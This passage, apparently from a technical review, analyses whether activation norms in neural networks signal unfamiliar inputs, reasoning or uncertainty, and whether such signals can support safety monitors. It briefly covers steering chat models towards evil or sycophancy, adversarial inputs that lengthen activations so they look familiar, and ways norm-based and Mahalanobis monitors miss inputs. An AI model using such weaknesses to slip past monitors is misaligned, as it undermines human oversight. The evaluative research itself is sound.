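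Steering was more successful when it pushed a chat model towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, chose the radius-based strength over the strongest fixed multiplier on 37 of 45 prompts, for both effect and coherence. A smaller judge, Mistral-7B, chose it on only 21.

Keeping the norm fixed does not make strong steering safe either. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares steering with and without a fixed norm while controlling for the angle. At high strengths, keeping the norm strictly fixed could sharply raise perplexity and reduce the model's abilities, while a method that let the norm grow often did less damage. By the rescaling identity, a longer vector at the same angle reduces the weight of every later update, so the remaining layers can change the steered state less when the norm grows.

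## Do unfamiliar inputs produce small activations?

Several experiments with image classifiers suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce small activations, but unfamiliar photographs can also produce large ones. If activations were always small on unfamiliar inputs, the network's predictions would be uncertain there, because a final hidden state with a small norm forces high entropy. But scaling up an input drives the confidence of almost any ReLU network toward 100%.

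### Scaling an input makes a ReLU network confident

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the result about scaling. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero. A network made of such units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat walls, and within each region its logits are $f(x) = Vx + a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and offset $a$. The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$:

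1. The regions are convex, so the ray $\alpha x$ cannot leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many, the ray stays in a single region from some $\alpha$ onward.
2. In that region, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$.
3. If $v_k\cdot x$ is larger than the product for any other class, every lead of class $k$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and its probability tends to 1.

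The theorem assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. It also excludes inputs for which two classes tie in step 3, but a randomly drawn input almost never produces a tie. Raising the temperature doesn't help, because dividing the logits by a constant only slows their growth.

Hein and colleagues also analyse an architecture that behaves differently, the radial basis function network. Its logits are weighted sums of $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$ over the training points $x_l$. Far from all training points, every term approaches zero, so the logits become nearly equal. For example, take a network with 10 classes and $\gamma = 1$, where the absolute differences between any two classes' weights sum to at most 100. If an input is at least 2.7 from the nearest training point, this network gives every class a probability between 9% and 11%.

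To test the theorem, they scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. They compared ordinary training with a method that also trains the network to have low confidence on noise images and on the nearby images where its confidence is highest. Scaling usually pushes pixels outside the valid range, so they also clipped the scaled images to that range and counted how often confidence exceeded 95%.

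| Training images | Median scale, ordinary training | Median scale, noise training | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | Overconfident after clipping, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | $3\times10^{15}$ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

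The theorem doesn't cover images with a limited pixel range, but the clipped images show that this limit alone offers little protection. Noise training helped a great deal on the clipped images, although it couldn't prevent overconfidence on inputs scaled up far enough.

The same networks were less confident than usual on real photographs of unfamiliar things. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and between 0.74 and 0.80 on four other photo datasets. That is still high for images that mostly belong to none of its classes.

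### What normalization does to the theorem

Image pipelines commonly subtract a fixed mean from the pixels and divide by a fixed standard deviation. The network remains piecewise linear, so the theorem still applies. The theorem also holds with *batch normalization*, which at test time rescales each coordinate using averages stored during training. The argument would fail if every image were scaled to the same length, because $x$ and $\alpha x$ would become the same input.

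LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the size of their input vector, so a network that contains them is not piecewise linear. Suppose the part of the network before the first normalization layer is piecewise linear. Far along the ray, the vector entering that layer is $\alpha v + c$ for fixed $v$ and $c$. As $\alpha$ grows, the vector's direction approaches that of $v$ (unless $v$ is zero or, for LayerNorm, has all entries equal), and the output approaches a fixed distribution instead of certainty. That distribution can still be extremely confident, since the upper limit on confidence after a final normalization was only $2\times10^{-23}$ below 1 in the earlier example.

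If we multiply all token embeddings in a pre-norm transformer by $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow, the blocks' updates stay bounded while the embeddings grow. In the limit, the model predicts the next token as if the blocks had added nothing to the embeddings. A prompt cannot cause this, because a user chooses the tokens but not the length of their embeddings. The theorem therefore has no direct bearing on text prompts.

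### Changing what the input depicts

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) changed the content of inputs instead of their scale. They rotated digits, added noise to photographs, or replaced photographs with sketches of the same kinds of object. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to move towards a constant close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions, in convolutional networks and in a small text transformer.

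The researchers traced the drift to shrinking activations in image networks. In the later layers, the vector $W\phi$ (the layer's weight matrix times its input) was shorter for shifted images than for training images. The weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions, and the activations for shifted images were less aligned with those directions. With less signal from the input, the layers' learned offsets dominated the output. When they set a late hidden state to zero, the remaining offsets produced roughly the constant prediction.

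Layer normalization didn't remove the pattern in tests on digits and CIFAR-10. A vector of fixed length can still produce a short output if it lies mostly in directions that the next matrix shrinks almost to zero.

The constant prediction isn't always cautious. If 99% of the examples used to train a harm filter are harmless, a filter that drifts towards the label frequencies will call unfamiliar text harmless with 99% confidence. A designer can get a better constant by changing the loss. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best estimate without seeing the image is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. The model therefore abstained more often as the images became noisier, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

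### A lower bound for training data

Kang and colleagues also prove that activations on training data cannot be too short. Their theorem concerns a ReLU network without offsets, with $L$ layers of width $m$, that sorts inputs of norm at most 1 into two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$. It assumes that:

- the network fits all $N$ training examples with margin $\gamma$, meaning that $y_i f(x_i) \ge \gamma$ for each input $x_i$ with label $y_i$;
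- no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than $C_0^{1/L}$;
- $C_1$ is a constant of at least $C_0^{3L/2}$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, the activation $h_j$ at any layer $j$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\|h_j(x)\| \ge \frac{1}{C_0}\left(\gamma - \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C_1\log m}{N\gamma}\right)\right).$$

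The average is over the whole distribution that the training data came from, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The main term arises because the layers after $j$ can stretch a vector by at most $C_0$ in total (for $C_0\ge1$), so an output of size $\gamma$ requires an activation of length at least $\gamma/C_0$. The subtracted terms account for going from the training examples to new inputs from the same distribution.

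Those terms can be very large. With $C_0 = 2$, ten layers, a width of 1,000 and a margin of 1, $C_1$ is at least 32,768. Even without the hidden factors, the bound is vacuous with fewer than about 226,000 training examples. With twenty layers, that threshold rises to about 7 billion.

The theorem sets no upper limit for unfamiliar inputs. A companion result does, but only for inputs whose activations at some layer have almost no component along one particular direction, and its limit includes a term that remains even when that component is zero. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs usually have almost no component along that direction.

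### Why both results hold

In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies every activation by $\alpha$. The norm of an image's activations therefore depends on both what the image depicts and its scale. If a noise image's activations have a tenth the norm of a familiar photograph's, multiplying the noise image's pixels by ten makes the norms equal. Hein's theorem applies when the content is fixed and the scale grows without limit, while Kang's analysis covers inputs within a ball of radius 1.

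Unfamiliar inputs don't always produce short activations, even when their scale is fixed. Kang and colleagues report that digits altered to fool a classifier produced longer activations than the originals at every layer they measured, and outputs further from the constant. An attacker can therefore lengthen the activations to make an input look familiar. A model that estimates age from photographs of faces had shorter activations on blurred images but longer ones on images with impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels. It also predicted higher ages on the noisy images, perhaps because it treated rough texture as wrinkles.

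### Using the norm as a detector

Many researchers have tried to use the norm to detect *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. The usual method accepts an input as in-distribution if the norm of its feature vector (the hidden state at a chosen layer) exceeds a threshold.

One explanation for the difference in length comes from the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct class. Write the final feature vector as $h = s\,u$, with length $s$ and direction $u$. For correct class $y$, the slope of the loss with respect to the length is

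$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s} = \sum_j p_j\, w_j\cdot u - w_y\cdot u.$$

This is negative whenever the correct class scores above the probability-weighted average, as it does for every correctly classified example without an exact tie. Lengthening the vector therefore always lowers the loss on such an example. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to explain why training produces long features. The effect applies only to training examples, so features that respond to familiar classes grow, while other features need not.

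Park and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection*, object that this can't be the general cause. Weight decay shortened all the features in their experiment, yet familiar and unfamiliar inputs remained clearly separated. They argue instead that the norm of a layer equals the confidence of a classifier hidden in that layer. This is plausible because the length of $h$ is the largest value of $u\cdot h$ over all vectors $u$ of length 1, so $\|h\|$ would be the top logit in a classifier with one class for every direction. If the norm is a kind of confidence, it can be too high on unfamiliar inputs, as ordinary confidence can. Park and colleagues also propose a version of the norm that accounts for how strongly neurons are switched off.

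Training with normalized features provides more evidence against the cross-entropy explanation. As with a final RMSNorm, the loss then does not directly reward length. But *T2FNorm* (2023) found that in a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way, norms before normalization averaged 0.9 to 1 for familiar images and 0.15 for unfamiliar ones. *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas et al., 2023) likewise found that the norm was a good indicator of uncertainty after such training and a much weaker one without it.

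### The layer matters

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues found that unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block, so the norms for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped. The two groups were easy to separate one block earlier. To choose a block without using unfamiliar data, the researchers cut training images into nine tiles, shuffled the tiles, and picked the block whose norm fell most.

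The false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Averaged over six datasets, the rate for a detector using the activation norm was 25.7% on ResNet-18, compared with 29.1% for the best rival method. On a wider network, it was 13.5%, compared with 28.7%. But the ResNet-18 average includes rates of 0.07% on one set of scenes and 62.5% on another. On ImageNet, the norm beat other detectors on two architectures but did poorly on ResNet-50.

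### When a small norm makes an input look familiar

A different kind of detector measures how far a feature vector lies from those of known classes. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. It rejects an input if

$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

is too large. The underlying model assumes that every class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance. In a space of many dimensions, the norms within a class should then be nearly equal.

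*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that real norms vary much more than assumed, both within and between classes. Four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training had very different norm distributions, and only one of them roughly fitted the assumption.

In most of the models they examined, a short feature vector had a small distance, so the detector treated the image as familiar whatever it showed. In SwinV2-B, an image model with 1,024 features, they multiplied the features of unfamiliar images by a constant and left those of familiar images alone. The detector rejected every unfamiliar image at double the original norm but accepted all of them at half the norm, and it also accepted the zero vector.

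By the definition of $\Sigma$, training vectors lie at an average squared distance of 1,024 from their own class mean. The detector treats the zero vector as familiar if its squared distance from any class mean, $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, is below the threshold. This type of detector is therefore weakest on unfamiliar inputs that produce small activations, such as images of a single colour.

The remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Across 44 ImageNet models and five unfamiliar datasets, this lowered the average false positive rate from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped 41 of the models. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, a set of photographs checked to contain no ImageNet classes, the rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The original detector also failed between 5 and 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, depending on which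 of three models it used, while the normalized version passed them all. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports a similar benefit from normalizing features in a detector that estimates how likely those features are.

Müller and Hein also compared the norms. Noise images often had short feature vectors, but the natural photographs in NINCO tended to have longer ones than ImageNet images. This contradicts the assumption behind norm-based detectors, including the one by Park and colleagues, that unfamiliar inputs have shorter feature vectors. Müller and Hein suspect that such detectors need special training, and note that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

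The type of shift may explain much of the disagreement with Kang and colleagues, who mostly used degraded or redrawn images of familiar classes. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal can contain fur, eyes and legs, so it may strongly activate many learned features.

### Detectors across training methods

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detectors on convolutional networks trained in three ways and on fine-tuned vision transformers. No type of detector was best in every setting. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the logits did best for mild shifts, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. On the transformers, the leading methods mostly measured how poorly a few main directions could reconstruct the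 features.

None of the 22 scores was the raw norm, although one uses it in part. Normalizing the features improved the Mahalanobis detector in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on transformers, but the detector was still rarely among the best on these small-image datasets. On ImageNet, the normalized version won most often, in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the original. A developer whose norm threshold works on one network therefore has to retest it after changing the architecture or the training method.

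### Familiarity signals in language models

Kang and colleagues' evidence from a text transformer is weaker than their image results. The transformer classified Amazon reviews, and to amplify the shift, they kept only the new users' reviews that it misclassified. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could move the average output towards the constant. Their measurements of shrinking activations came from image networks.

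For text, familiar inputs might produce smaller activations than unfamiliar ones. Among the word vectors that Oyama and colleagues studied, those for common words such as "the" tended to be shorter than those for words with more specific uses.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested a related statistic in four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts asked for one sentence about an athlete, writer, musician or city. In each category, 42 names were famous, 42 were real but obscure and 42 were invented. At the last token of the prompt, Brzezinka took the activations $a$ inside each feed-forward part, capped the largest values, and computed

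$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons account for most of the activity, and the entropy $S$ is high when the activity is spread across many neurons. Multiplying $a$ by any positive number leaves both unchanged, so they contain no information about the norm.

The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that the measure correctly orders a random pair of names, one from each group, and 0.5 is chance. The measure separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so the result doesn't depend on odd invented spellings. These figures use the best layer for each model, but choosing the layer on half of the athletes and testing on the other half still gave 0.93 to 0.97.

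Individual layers were less reliable. In the smallest model, capping the top 5% of activations instead of the top 1% reduced the entropy measure's AUROC at one layer from 0.94 to 0.51, although another layer still reached 0.91.

Neither measure reliably indicated whether an answer would be correct. Among famous athletes, they separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the entropy of the first answer token did. By a strict standard, the smallest model answered correctly for none of the 42 athletes and the largest for 19, even though both models separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly.

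The signal didn't make the models cautious either. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models refused twice and hedged once. A monitor built on this statistic could flag unfamiliar names but would miss many false statements about famous people. Recording $\|a\|$ on the same prompts would directly test whether the norm also differs between familiar and unfamiliar names.

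## Does a larger hidden state mean that a language model is reasoning or unsure?

In several Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, larger hidden-state norms correlate with step-by-step reasoning and with uncertain predictions. A published theorem is meant to explain this correlation, but its error terms are too large to guarantee much. Some tokens also have very large hidden-state norms regardless of the text.

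*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes the norm of the residual stream as a measure of how intensively a model is reasoning, and uses sparse autoencoders for comparison.

### Sparse autoencoders and reasoning features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It computes $m$ non-negative numbers $z_i$, where $m$ is larger than the width $d$, and uses them to rebuild the state:

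$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat h = \sum_{i=1}^m z_i\, d_i.$$

Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$. The second term pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero, so only a few directions describe each token. Researchers call each direction $d_i$ a *feature* and $z_i$ its activation. They infer what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it.

Zhang and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on a model's hidden states from MMLU-Pro exam questions. The model answered each question twice, once with a chain of thought and once without. They used the term *reasoning features* for the features whose average activation differed most between the two sets of answers.

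### The theorem

The theorem compares the average hidden state over a thinking response, $\bar h_{\text{think}}$, with the average over a direct answer, $\bar h_{\text{direct}}$. It makes four assumptions:

1. The feature directions have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another.
2. The autoencoder's reconstruction error is at most a small number $\epsilon$.
3. $\bar h_{\text{direct}}$ is nearly equal to a base part, and $\bar h_{\text{think}}$ is the same base part plus a reasoning part that is nearly perpendicular to it.
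4. The autoencoder describes the base part and the reasoning part with separate features.

If the directions were exactly perpendicular and the reconstruction exact, $\|h\|^2$ would equal $\sum_i z_i^2$. Zhang and colleagues call this the energy decomposition and bound its error:

$$\Big|\,\|h\|^2 - \sum_i z_i^2\Big| \le 2\epsilon\|h\| + 3\epsilon^2 + O(\epsilon_{\text{orth}}\|z\|^2),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{orth}}$ is the overlap (the dot product) between different directions. By Pythagoras, the growth in squared norm, $\Delta = \|\bar h_{\text{think}}\|^2 - \|\bar h_{\text{direct}}\|^2$, is then about the squared length of the reasoning part. The theorem concludes that the total increase in reasoning activations satisfies

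$$c_1\sqrt{\Delta - \epsilon_{\text{total}}} \;\le \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{reasoning}} \Delta z_i \;\le\; c_2\sqrt{\Delta + \epsilon_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{total}}$ adds up the errors for both averages.

Suppose there are no errors, the base part has length 4 and the reasoning part has length 3. The thinking average then has length 5, so $\Delta = 25 - 16 = 9$ and $\sqrt\Delta = 3$. If a single feature makes up the reasoning part, its activation is 3. If nine equally active features make it up, each has activation 1 and the sum is 9. The norm is the same in both cases, which is why the theorem gives a range.

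### Problems with the proof

At most $d$ directions can all be perpendicular to each other in $d$ dimensions. For $m > d$ directions of length 1, the average squared overlap is at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$, which approaches $1/d$ when $m$ is much larger than $d$. At a width of 4,096, a typical overlap is therefore at least about 1/64, or 0.016. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.0173 in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B, so their directions are about as close to perpendicular as possible.

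That may still not be close enough. If 64 features are equally active and every pair overlaps by 1/64, the cross terms add up to 63/64 of the main term, and $\|h\|^2$ is nearly twice $\sum z_i^2$. If the overlaps had random signs, they would mostly cancel and leave an error of around 2%, but features that are active together may well point in related directions. The proof has to cover the worst case, so its $O(\cdot)$ hides a factor of $m$, which is many thousands.

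Averaging over tokens causes a second problem. The theorem's statement sets $c_2 = \sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of reasoning features active on one token, but an average over a whole response includes every feature active on any of its tokens. The last line of the proof instead uses the total number of reasoning features, which is the right number for averages. Zhang and colleagues count 668 reasoning features, and $\sqrt{668}$ is about 26, so even without errors, the sum could lie anywhere between 1 and 26 times $\sqrt\Delta$.

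The reconstruction error alone is enough to make the lower bound uninformative. Averaged over the last quarter of layers in the two models, the base part has length 186, the reasoning part has length 117, and the cosine between them is 0.057, so the thinking average has length 225 and $\Delta$ is about 16,100. The reported reconstruction error is 8.7%. If that is a share of the vector's length, the error formula allows an error of about 10,000 for the thinking average and 6,800 for the direct one. Their sum exceeds $\Delta$, so the lower bound is the square root of a negative number. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages over layers and models, but the real errors may be larger. The reported cosines between original and rebuilt states, 0.993 and 0.983, imply errors of at least 12% and 18%.

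The measurements support the third assumption in late layers, where the cosine was small (0.057), but at layer 5 it was 0.31. The check of the fourth assumption is weaker evidence than it looks. The 668 reasoning features rebuild the reasoning direction with a cosine of 0.95, but Zhang and colleagues chose those features because they differ most between the two kinds of response, so the close match largely follows from how they were chosen.

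The theorem concerns the length of the average hidden state, while a monitor would measure the length of each token's hidden state, so even a perfect proof wouldn't cover what the monitor measures. For example, two hidden states of length 10 that point in opposite directions have an average of length 0.

### Do the features track reasoning?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features selected by the same kind of contrast. A chain of thought differs from other text in its wording as well as its reasoning, so a feature may respond only to words such as "wait" or "but". For each of the top 100 features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly into ordinary text. This alone raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features.

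A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. Some were texts that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't activate it. None of the 248 features met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, and Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could still be spread over many features.

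Zhang and colleagues found words such as "but", "so", "thus" and "if" at high activations in late layers. These words structure an argument, but they also occur in text that contains no argument. The norm may therefore correlate with these features because it correlates with a style of writing.

### The measured correlations

Across layers, the rank correlation between the norm and the activation of reasoning features was between 0.84 and 0.88 in three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3 model. A rank correlation of 1 means that the layers are in the same order on both measures. These correlations overstate the connection because any two quantities that rise with depth, as these do, will be strongly correlated across layers. Comparing tokens within a single layer would be a fairer test.

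In the last quarter of layers, the correlation with the entropy of the final output was between 0.52 and 0.67. Depth cannot produce this correlation so easily, because each token has the same final entropy at every layer. This is the more informative result, although its positive sign is less expected.

Zhang and colleagues found that longer residual stream vectors, measured before the final normalization, go with higher entropy. This doesn't conflict with the bound showing that a short vector before the unembedding matrix forces high entropy, because the bound concerns the normalized vector, whose length hardly varies.

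Zhang and colleagues also computed an output entropy at each late layer by multiplying the hidden state by the unembedding matrix without the normalization. This entropy correlated negatively with the true final entropy, between −0.23 and −0.35. A likely reason is that skipping the normalization makes states with large norms look confident, although they tend to be the uncertain ones in these models.

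The relationship may not hold elsewhere. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that a large norm does not necessarily mean high entropy, and that average norms differ too much between architectures to compare directly. In its measurements, uncertainty correlated with how far the hidden state moved from one token to the next.

### Why might uncertain predictions have longer states?

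The possible explanations for why longer hidden states accompany less certain predictions are all conjectures. Entropy neurons would produce this correlation, since they can lengthen the residual vector and flatten the output distribution at the same time. Late layers might also write the directions of several candidate tokens into the residual stream. Two perpendicular contributions of length 10 add up to a vector of length about 14, so two equally likely candidates would produce a longer state than a single candidate would. Or the type of word might affect both length and uncertainty, since many continuations are possible after "but" or "so", and such tokens could have long states for unrelated reasons.

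Zhang and colleagues suggest that training lengthens the hidden states of difficult tokens. When the model gives the correct token a low probability, the slope of the loss with respect to the hidden state is large, so training corrects the state strongly, and they think these corrections gradually increase its norm. But their formula omits the final normalization. Sharma and Vu proved that when it is included, lengthening the state doesn't directly reduce the loss. Zhang and colleagues also argue that critical tokens need more sharply separated logits and therefore longer states. If so, entropy would be lower at high norms, contrary to their data.

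### Shrinking the longest states

To test whether high-norm states matter, Zhang and colleagues multiplied them by 0.1 in the last quarter of layers. As a control, they shrank the states of the same proportion of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows accuracy when they shrank the states of 1% of tokens per layer. The Llama model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1.

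| Model and test | Unchanged | Random tokens shrunk | High-norm tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, AIME (competition maths) | 66.3% | 43.3% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.8% | 46.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K (school maths) | 96.1% | 90.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 8B, AIME | 36.7% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Llama 8B, GPQA | 50.5% | 48.6% | 47.6% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.9% |

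Shrinking high-norm tokens did more damage in every row, though the difference is small for Llama. Under the rescaling identity, multiplying a state by 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying all later updates by 10. If updates are about equally long, this should turn a short state further than a long one. Even so, shrinking the high-norm tokens did more damage, which suggests that they were more important than average.

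The experiment doesn't show that high-norm tokens were important for reasoning in particular. In one example, Qwen3 had to work out how much money three friends shared. Shrinking 271 randomly chosen tokens out of 2,048 filled the text with stray characters, but it still reached the right answer, $120. Shrinking 91 high-norm tokens reduced the text to fragments and repeated dollar signs. A model that can no longer write coherent text will also fail at maths. A better control would shrink random tokens of the same type and position as the high-norm ones.

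### Using the norm to improve answers

Zhang and colleagues also built three methods that use the norm while a model runs, without further training:

- When a token's norm is unusually high for the current text, the model runs the same layer on it again.
- The model stores long hidden states and later adds the most similar one to the current state.
- The model writes several answers, and the method picks the one with the strongest norm signal in the later layers.

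The average relative gain was 4.5% over all tests and 9.1% on difficult reasoning tasks. For example, a rise from 50% to 52.3% is a relative gain of about 4.5%. Repeating layers raised Qwen3-4B's score from 60% to 70% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 95.4% to 95.5% on GSM8K.

The AIME score fell to 23% with a fixed norm threshold instead of one that adapts to each text, and to 37% with up to eight repeats. On factual questions from the NQ-Open dataset, repeating layers lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 28.8% to 25.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model overthinks questions that need only recall.

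These gains show that the norm can be a useful trigger, but they don't show what it measures. Repeating layers may help at many tokens, so testing whether the norm is a good way to choose them requires a comparison with the same number of repeats at random tokens. The simplest form of answer selection adds up the norms of all tokens, which favours long answers. Length also confounds the finding that hard tests such as AIME have much larger total norms than easy ones, since hard questions lead to longer chains of thought. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm reflects a mixture of factors, including the task's difficulty and subject.

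### Massive activations

In most language models, a few tokens have hidden states in which a handful of coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call these large values *massive activations*. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text and found that over 98% developed massive activations in each of seven Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 3 8B, 127,956 of 128,256 tokens did. The same tokens rarely developed them at later positions, although full stops and line breaks sometimes do.

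Usually one or two early feed-forward parts create the large values. For an affected coordinate, such a part computes approximately

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda\, d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state, $s$ a fixed direction of length 1, $\theta$ the angle between them and $\lambda$ a large constant. At a width of 4,096, a cosine of 0.05 gives $10\lambda$ and a cosine of 0.5 gives $1{,}024\lambda$. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns it towards $s$. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the effect to a single coordinate of the vector entering the feed-forward part. Massive activations appear once that coordinate passes a certain value.

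After that, the residual connections carry the large values until one or a few late parts cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. In between, the norm contains almost no information about the text. If one coordinate is 3,000 and the others together have length 60, doubling the others raises the norm by only 0.06%, from 3,000.6 to 3,002.4. The normalized copies of different affected tokens are also nearly identical, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the states of these tokens stay highly consistent across inputs and layers.

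Massive activations probably don't explain Zhang and colleagues' average curves, which stay fairly flat for three-quarters of the network and then rise, whereas massive activations appear early and vanish near the end. But they may have affected the shrinking experiment. In Qwen3-8B, massive activations last until the 70th of 72 attention and feed-forward parts, so they are present in most of the layers where the experiment took place. The published algorithm shrinks every token above the threshold, which would include these. If a coordinate has the value $S$ and the experiment reduces it to $0.1S$, the late part that normally cancels it still adds about $-S$, because its input is normalized and so hardly changes. This leaves $-0.9S$ where there should be almost nothing, and for such tokens that failed cancellation would cause the damage.

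Models don't need these extreme values to predict text well. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models whose largest activation was normally 3,818. Adding an RMSNorm to the output of each part reduced it to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Training without weight decay raised it to 12,275, with a perplexity of 10.4. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had earlier traced outlier coordinates in GPT-2-style models to optimizers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight. The same coordinates were outliers whatever the input, and a modified optimizer removed the outliers without loss of performance.

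A norm-based monitor should therefore leave out the first token and other tokens with massive activations, or measure the norm without the affected coordinates. Otherwise a single token can greatly raise the average. If 99 tokens have norm 100 and one has norm 10,000, the average is 199.

### Networks whose layers ignore the norm

The norm-agnostic networks of Figliolia and Millidge offer a partial test of whether models need the norm to vary. Each layer reads only the stream's direction, a vector $r$ of length $\sqrt d$, and not its scale $\rho$. The network removes the part of the layer's output that is parallel to $r$, scales the remainder to a vector $n$ of length $\sqrt d$, and updates both:

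$$r' = \frac{r + a\,n}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}, \qquad \rho' = \rho\,\sqrt{1+a^2}.$$

A small learned gate computes the step size $a$ from $r$. If $a = 0.1$, the layer turns the state by 5.7 degrees and lengthens it by 0.5%. The norm cannot shrink in this design, and its growth shows how far the layers have turned the state in total, so it measures processing by construction. At the output, $\rho$ multiplies all the logits, so for a given direction, a longer state always means a more confident prediction. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite relationship in Qwen3 and Llama.

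Figliolia and Millidge trained models with 900 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, at five depths from 18 to 40 layers. The norm-agnostic version had a lower training loss than an ordinary transformer at every depth, and the gap grew with depth. At 40 layers, it scored 53.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, while the ordinary transformer scored 51.5%. At 18 layers, its residual norm was about 120 times smaller than the ordinary transformer's. The tendency of many tokens to attend to the first one also largely disappeared.

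So layers can work well without any access to the norm, at least at this size. But the new networks still use the norm at the output, and the gate now limits how far an update turns the stream, as the norm did before. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the lower loss may not come only from separating norm and direction.

Their measurements on the ordinary transformers suggest that the norm could carry information that the direction lacks. They grouped hidden states by direction into 32,000 clusters and found that norms within a cluster commonly differed from the cluster's average by 20% to 30%, so the direction alone doesn't determine the norm. This doesn't show that any such information concerns reasoning, and they did not test these small models on long chains of thought.

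## Which of these bounds could support a safety argument?

None of the bounds on activation norms can show by itself that a language model is safe. Most are so loose for a model of realistic size that they rule out almost nothing, and the rest limit a quantity that has little connection to harm. Some can still support narrower claims, such as that rounding errors will not change a monitor's verdict.

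### What a safety case contains

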